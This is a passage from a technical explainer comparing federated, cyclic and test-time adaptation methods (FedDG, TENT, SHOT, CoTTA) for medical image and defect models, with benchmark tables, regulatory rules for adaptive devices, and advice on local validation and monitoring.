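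The standard method, federated averaging, gives larger sites more influence. If site $k$ has $N_k$ examples and returns the weights $\theta_k$, and $N$ is the total number of examples, the new model is

$$\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\theta_k.$$

If each site takes only one training step per round, using all its data, site $k$ returns $\theta - \eta g_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ is the site's gradient. The average is $\theta - \eta\sum_k (N_k/N)\,g_k$, which is exactly the result of one step of joint training.

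Averaging no longer matches joint training if the sites train for longer between averages. In the earlier example with two weights, site A's loss is lowest at (1, 1) and site B's at (2, 2). If both sites train to completion in every round, the average is always (1.5, 1.5). The two losses then add up to 3.03, compared with 1.00 for joint training.

Averaging is harder when sites have different classes. Zhao and colleagues split a dataset by class among simulated institutions and found that performance fell by up to 55%, depending on how uneven the split was. Production lines that each have their own typical defects could have the same problem.

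At its best, federated averaging matches joint training, so it also learns the same shortcuts.

### Passing one model from hospital to hospital

Chang and colleagues (2018) studied a simpler arrangement in which hospitals train a model one after another. In the single-pass version, each hospital trains the model once and passes it on, which is plain fine-tuning. In the cyclic version, the hospitals pass the model around repeatedly, and each trains it only briefly before passing it on. This produced better models, but most of the hospitals in the study were random portions of one dataset, so their data were unusually alike.

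In *Federated learning in medicine* (2020), Sheller, Edwards and colleagues divided the data by the actual hospitals it came from. Their network outlined brain tumours on MRI scans of 210 patients from ten institutions, which had between 4 and 88 patients each. They tested it on 18 patients from Washington University and 29 from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, which took no part in training. They also left each of the ten institutions out of training in turn. The table gives Dice scores.

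| Method | Each institution held back in turn | Washington University | MD Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on pooled data | 0.840 | 0.782 | 0.828 |
| Federated averaging | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Cyclic, best version kept | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| Cyclic, random version kept | 0.804 | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Single pass | 0.785 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
| Largest institution alone | – | 0.731 | 0.773 |

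Federated averaging scored within about one point of training on pooled data at every unseen hospital. The single pass did worse, and much of its score may have come from the largest institution, which had 88 patients. The researchers ordered the institutions from smallest to largest, so training ended there. Compared with training on that institution alone, the single pass gained 0.020 at Washington University and 0.008 at MD Anderson, while federated averaging gained 0.040 and 0.047.

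The model trained jointly on pooled data still did worse at new hospitals. It scored 0.862 on held-out patients from the ten institutions, but 0.080 lower at Washington University and 0.034 lower at MD Anderson.

Cyclic training did nearly as well as federated averaging, but only when the final model was chosen carefully. The model's accuracy rises and falls as it moves between hospitals, so stopping after a fixed number of cycles is risky. In the better version, each institution saved the model that scored highest on its own held-out patients. All the institutions then tested all the saved models and chose the best overall. Picking one of the saved models at random lowered the score at held-back institutions by 2.7 points.

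Repeated visits help because each is too short to undo much of what the model learned elsewhere, and the next cycle can restore what was lost. In the two-weight example, a single pass ends at site B's best weights, (2, 2). If the model instead alternates between the sites, taking one small step at each with a learning rate of 0.02, it eventually settles at about (1.09, 1.91), the same as joint training to two decimal places. Each step at site A pulls the first weight back strongly because site A's loss is sensitive to that weight.

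### FedDG: exchanging the appearance of images

Federated averaging has no term that prepares the model for an unseen hospital. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, add one by letting hospitals exchange information about the appearance of their images. Like FR2Seg, the method changes an image's amplitudes (mostly shading) and keeps its phases (mostly anatomy):

1. Each hospital computes the amplitudes of all its images and puts them in a bank that every hospital can read. The phases stay at the hospital.
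2. During training, a hospital takes one of its own images and draws a random set of amplitudes from each other hospital. It mixes their low-frequency part with the image's own in a random proportion and keeps the image's phases.
3. The result has an appearance between the two hospitals' and keeps the expert's outline.
4. The model learns with a trial step like SMG-Learning's, taken on the original images and checked on the altered ones.
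5. A further term makes features at the edge of an organ resemble each other across appearances, and differ from features of the surrounding background.
6. The server averages the hospitals' models as usual.

The researchers tested this on prostate MRI from six sites and retinal photographs from four, holding back each site in turn. These are average Dice scores in per cent at the unseen site:

| Method | Prostate | Prostate, site E only | Retina |
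|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 85.57 | 80.38 | 85.01 |
| With BigAug | 85.99 | 81.20 | 85.46 |
| FedDG | 87.39 | 83.02 | 87.03 |

FedDG beat federated averaging at all six prostate sites, by 1.2 to 2.7 points. This consistency makes the gain believable, although the main results don't include a measure of spread. Both methods also did better at unseen sites as more hospitals took part. The comparison doesn't include joint training on pooled images, so we can't tell how much federated training itself reduced accuracy.

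The random exchange can also make some shortcuts less useful to the model. Suppose the scanner mark in the tumour example were a difference in shading, which low-frequency amplitudes capture. Images at other sites carry the mark half the time, so after a complete swap it would match the label only half the time. With equal weight on original and altered images from A and B, the mark would predict the label correctly for about 71% of the training data, and the true sign for 80%. The model would then rely mainly on the sign and score 80% at the target. The swap would leave a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray largely intact, because the token's position and sharp edges depend on phases and high frequencies.

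Sharing amplitudes could compromise privacy, because phase-retrieval algorithms can often recover an image from its amplitudes given some other information about it, such as that it has a large empty border. Liu and colleagues' statement that nobody can reconstruct an image from its amplitudes alone is therefore too strong as a guarantee. FR2Seg stores an average over a site, whereas FedDG's bank holds the amplitudes of individual patients' images. But with the paper's settings, FedDG swaps only about 7 × 7 of the 384 × 384 amplitudes, so hospitals could share roughly 49 numbers per greyscale image instead of 147,456, which would reveal much less.

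*Frequency-Based Federated Domain Generalization for Polyp Segmentation* (2024) takes a similar approach. It filters images in the frequency domain to remove background noise and reports better generalisation across datasets. Joint training is harder when one hospital has CT scans and another has MRI. *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) finds that existing methods have several limitations in this setting and that random intensity changes are relatively unexplored.

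### What training across sites requires

Federated and cyclic training both need every source site to keep its labelled data and remain available until training ends. In FedDG's experiments, every hospital took part in all 100 rounds. Sequential training needs each site only once, so it still works if a research permit later expires or a factory later closes a line.

The sites must also agree on software, labels and image preparation, and each needs a computer that can train the network. Sending the models is easier, since a hospital using a 47 MB ResNet-18 would send and receive about 9.4 GB in total over 100 rounds. Cyclic training needs no central server and only one hospital has to work at a time, but a hospital that drops out interrupts the cycle. The shared weights can still leak information about patients, even though the images stay on site.

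If hospital 1 still holds its images and only the developer's copy must be deleted, the results of Sheller and colleagues suggest that having hospital 1 take part in every training round would raise the Dice score at a new hospital by several points compared with a single pass. If the images no longer exist anywhere, neither approach is possible.

### TENT: making the model more certain

The other way to change the problem is to let the model learn from unlabelled images at the target site. *Tent* (2020) introduced a simple method, TENT, that needs only the trained model and the test images. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

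$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c.$$

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% tumour and 40% healthy has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20. Reducing the entropy therefore makes the model's predictions more definite.

Changing every weight this way could quickly ruin a network, so TENT changes very few. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of each feature, divide by its standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. TENT computes the mean and standard deviation from the target's images and uses entropy minimisation to update only the scales and shifts.

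This method suits a change of stain because normalising with the target's own mean removes a uniform difference in darkness. Like CORAL, it works less well when the mix of classes differs between hospitals.

### SHOT and CoTTA

Source-free methods usually adapt a model on a whole collection of target images before it is used. SHOT, a widely used method of this kind, freezes the classifier and retrains the feature extractor. *Complementary Domain Adaptation and Generalization for Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning* (Cho, Park and Kim, 2023) uses SHOT's two-part loss.

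The first, information maximisation, asks for certain predictions on each image but varied predictions overall. With $\bar{p}$ as the average prediction over $n$ target images, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) - H(\bar{p}).$$

Without the second term, a model could minimize the loss by confidently calling every image healthy. The second part of SHOT trains the model on pseudo-labels, which are labels the model itself assigns. SHOT computes an average feature vector for each class from the model's own predictions, then gives each image the label of the closest average.

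The second term works best when the classes are about equally common at the target. On WM-811K, it would push the model towards assigning a ninth of the wafers to each class, although about 85% of the wafers have no failure pattern.

CoTTA addresses a target that keeps changing, as when a camera slowly gets dirty. It keeps two copies of the model, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

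$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. The teacher can also average its predictions over several altered versions of an image. At each step, CoTTA resets a small random share of the student's weights to their values before adaptation, which limits how far the model can drift. If it reset 1% at each step, about 63% of the weights would have gone back at least once after 100 steps.

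### How confident errors grow

All three methods learn from the model's own answers, so they can reinforce its mistakes. In the tumour example, the best weights after training at site A are 1.39 for the true sign and 2.94 for the scanner mark. At the target, the two cues disagree on 74% of images. On those images, the model follows the mark with 83% confidence and is wrong 97% of the time.

If the developer minimises the entropy there, one step of size 1 on the two weights raises the mark's to 3.12 and lowers the sign's to 1.24, because both changes make the model more certain when the cues disagree. Its confidence on those images rises to 87%, but its answers stay the same. Further steps make the model rely more and more on the shortcut.

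*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that entropy minimisation can accumulate errors in this way, and reports that learning from very uncertain images can lower accuracy. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), a common remedy is to update the model only on images whose entropy is below a threshold. This helps if confident answers are usually right. In the tumour example, the model is most confident, at nearly 99%, when the cues agree, but at the target it is wrong for 69% of those images too.

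Furqon, Pratama and colleagues (2025) note in *Source-Free Cross-Domain Continual Learning* that wrong pseudo-labels do more harm because deep networks tend to be overconfident. Their method gets a second prediction from a frozen model trained on images and captions, and gives uncertain images less weight. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is harder to achieve for wafer maps than for everyday photographs.

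### The adaptation baselines on Camelyon17 and WM-811K

Janetzky and colleagues compared three adaptation methods with plain fine-tuning. They let each update the model on unlabelled target data, which their own methods couldn't use. SHOT++ is an extended version of SHOT. The figures are accuracy in per cent for Camelyon17 and macro F1 × 100 for WM-811K, with standard errors over three runs.

| Method | Camelyon17 | WM-811K | Average of six datasets |
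|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.9 ± 2.1 | 82.8 ± 0.3 | 50.4 |
| TENT | 91.4 ± 2.1 | 77.1 ± 0.4 | 53.6 |
| CoTTA | 82.5 ± 2.4 | 78.2 ± 0.3 | 49.5 |
| SHOT++ | 67.8 ± 6.6 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 36.2 |

TENT needs no images from earlier hospitals, yet on Camelyon17 it nearly matched the best method with a replay buffer, which scored 91.7%. Its gain over fine-tuning is plausible, since the hospitals differ mainly in staining and the classes are balanced, but the standard errors are too large to be sure how big the gain is.

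On WM-811K, TENT lost 5.7 points, far more than the uncertainty. A likely reason is that the failure patterns are rare. When most wafers are "none", making the model more certain can turn doubtful cases of a rare pattern into confident "none" answers, which lowers macro F1 sharply. Per-class scores would show whether this happened.

SHOT++ also did badly on Camelyon17, where the classes are equally common, so class imbalance doesn't explain every failure. TENT lowered accuracy on rotated digits from 39.5% to 28.0% but raised it on the forest-cover data from 8.1% to 36.8%, so a poor starting model doesn't predict failure either. A developer can't tell from these results whether adaptation will help at a particular site.

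### Working before, during and after adaptation

A hospital needs usable answers from the first day, before the model has adapted. In *DEJA VU*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the time before and during adaptation the "Unfamiliar Period". In their setting, the model is trained on one labelled domain and then applied to a series of unlabelled ones.

Their method, RaTP, prepares for unfamiliar domains with augmentation. It passes each image through several small networks with random weights and mixes the results with the original. To limit wrong labels, it adds altered versions only of target images on which the model is at least 80% confident. It assigns pseudo-labels in three steps:

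1. It takes the more confident half of the images and computes an average feature vector for each class.
2. It selects the half of all the images that lie closest to those averages.
3. It labels every image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that selection.

A few wrong labels then have less influence than they would on a single class average. The last component brings features of the same class together across domains, and distillation from the previous model limits forgetting.

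Cho and colleagues argue that adapting to one domain and preparing for others can conflict, so their method, CoDAG, keeps two models. One adapts to the current domain with SHOT's loss and produces pseudo-labels. The other trains on those pseudo-labels with strong augmentation and becomes the starting point for adapting to the next domain.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues object in *Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling* (2025) that a single classifier may not suit every domain. When it does not, the third term of Ben-David and colleagues' limit is large. Sun and colleagues keep a separate classifier for each domain. For a new image, their method estimates how much the image resembles each earlier domain and weights the classifiers' answers accordingly. It then combines the result with evidence from similar stored images.

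The table shows their comparison on digits from five sources. Scores are accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten orders. The first column averages the scores on each domain before the model has trained on it.

| Method | Before adapting | Right after adapting | After adapting to later domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT++ | 62.3 | 81.3 | 64.5 |
| TENT | 64.0 | 68.7 | 66.1 |
| RaTP | 76.8 | 88.7 | 85.0 |
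| CoDAG | 77.4 | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| Multi-prototype modelling | 79.3 | 94.3 | 88.8 |

SHOT++ adapted well but lost most of the benefit once it moved on to the next target. The three methods designed for this setting did better at every stage. Even the best of them scored 15 points lower before adaptation than right after it, so adapting to unlabelled target images can improve results substantially. The gap may be smaller for new patients, because the models were tested on the same images they had adapted to.

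The separate classifiers modestly raised the average across three datasets and all three stages, from 78.2% to 79.3%. The two other components brought it to 80.3%.

All three methods keep some earlier data. RaTP and multi-prototype modelling each keep 200 items from earlier domains, and CoDAG uses a small replay buffer. The tests cover digits, drawings and photographs, so it is unknown how well the methods work on medical images or defects.

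### What regulators allow after deployment

A medical device that changes in use may no longer be the device that a regulator assessed. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future changes authorised in advance. Congress created the legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

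- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, so adjusting a tumour detector to a local scanner could qualify.

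TENT in its usual form would fit such a plan poorly. It can change the model after every batch, but the plan requires testing against criteria set in advance, and the new images have no labels to test against. It would be more practical to adapt a copy of the model once, test that copy on labelled images from local patients, and release it only if it met the criteria.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation governs these changes. Most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. A hospital may make a device for its own use without a certificate under certain conditions, including that it doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. This condition matters for a group that wants to pass a model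 between its hospitals.

The EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the American one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, a problem similar to that of confident errors.

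As of late 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act originally set their start for August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Until they apply, a manufacturer can't rely on Article 43(4) to change a certified device.

Factory inspection systems usually fall outside the medical rules, so a manufacturer has more freedom to adapt them. A customer's contract may still require approval before the inspection process changes.

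### Local validation before use

Whatever the training method, the new hospital can test the finished model on its own patients before relying on it. It can do this safely by running the model on current images without showing staff the answers, then comparing those answers with diagnoses that doctors made independently. This tests how the model performs with the local scanner, patients and labelling habits together.

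The number of patients with the disease usually limits how precise such a test can be. If the model finds 18 of 20 tumours, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval runs from 85% to 94%. When one patient in ten has a tumour, collecting 200 tumour cases takes about 2,000 patients. Testing on more patches per slide can't substitute for more patients, because even thousands of patches from one slide share the same tissue and stain.

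Labelled local images also let the hospital adjust the threshold above which the model reports disease. This can correct for scores that are uniformly too high or too low without changing the network. A factory can do the same with good parts from the new line, photographed under that line's lamp, as long as it sets the threshold on some parts and checks the false-alarm rate on others. A new threshold can't fix a model that ranks healthy patients above sick ones, so a model that relies on a reversed shortcut needs to be retrained or replaced.

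### Monitoring during use

Scanners, stains and production settings keep changing after the first test. Without labels, a hospital can track how often the model predicts disease, how confident it is, and how its features are distributed. These measures detect only some failures.

In the tumour example, the model trained at site A reports a tumour for half the images both there and at the target, although its accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. Its average confidence falls only from 95% to 87%, and entropy minimisation would raise it again, removing the warning. However, the sign and the mark agree on 77% of images at A but only 26% at the target, so a hospital that tracked the covariance of these features would notice the change. It would still need labels to find out whether accuracy had fallen.

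A regular labelled sample can provide them. With 100 randomly chosen patients a month and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 points. A sudden fall to 80% would probably be noticeable within a month or two, but a fall of 3 points could take many months to confirm.

If the model adapts during use, the hospital should keep an unchanged copy and score both versions on the same sample. The version adapted with TENT would probably have scored higher on Camelyon17, but the unchanged model would have scored higher on WM-811K.
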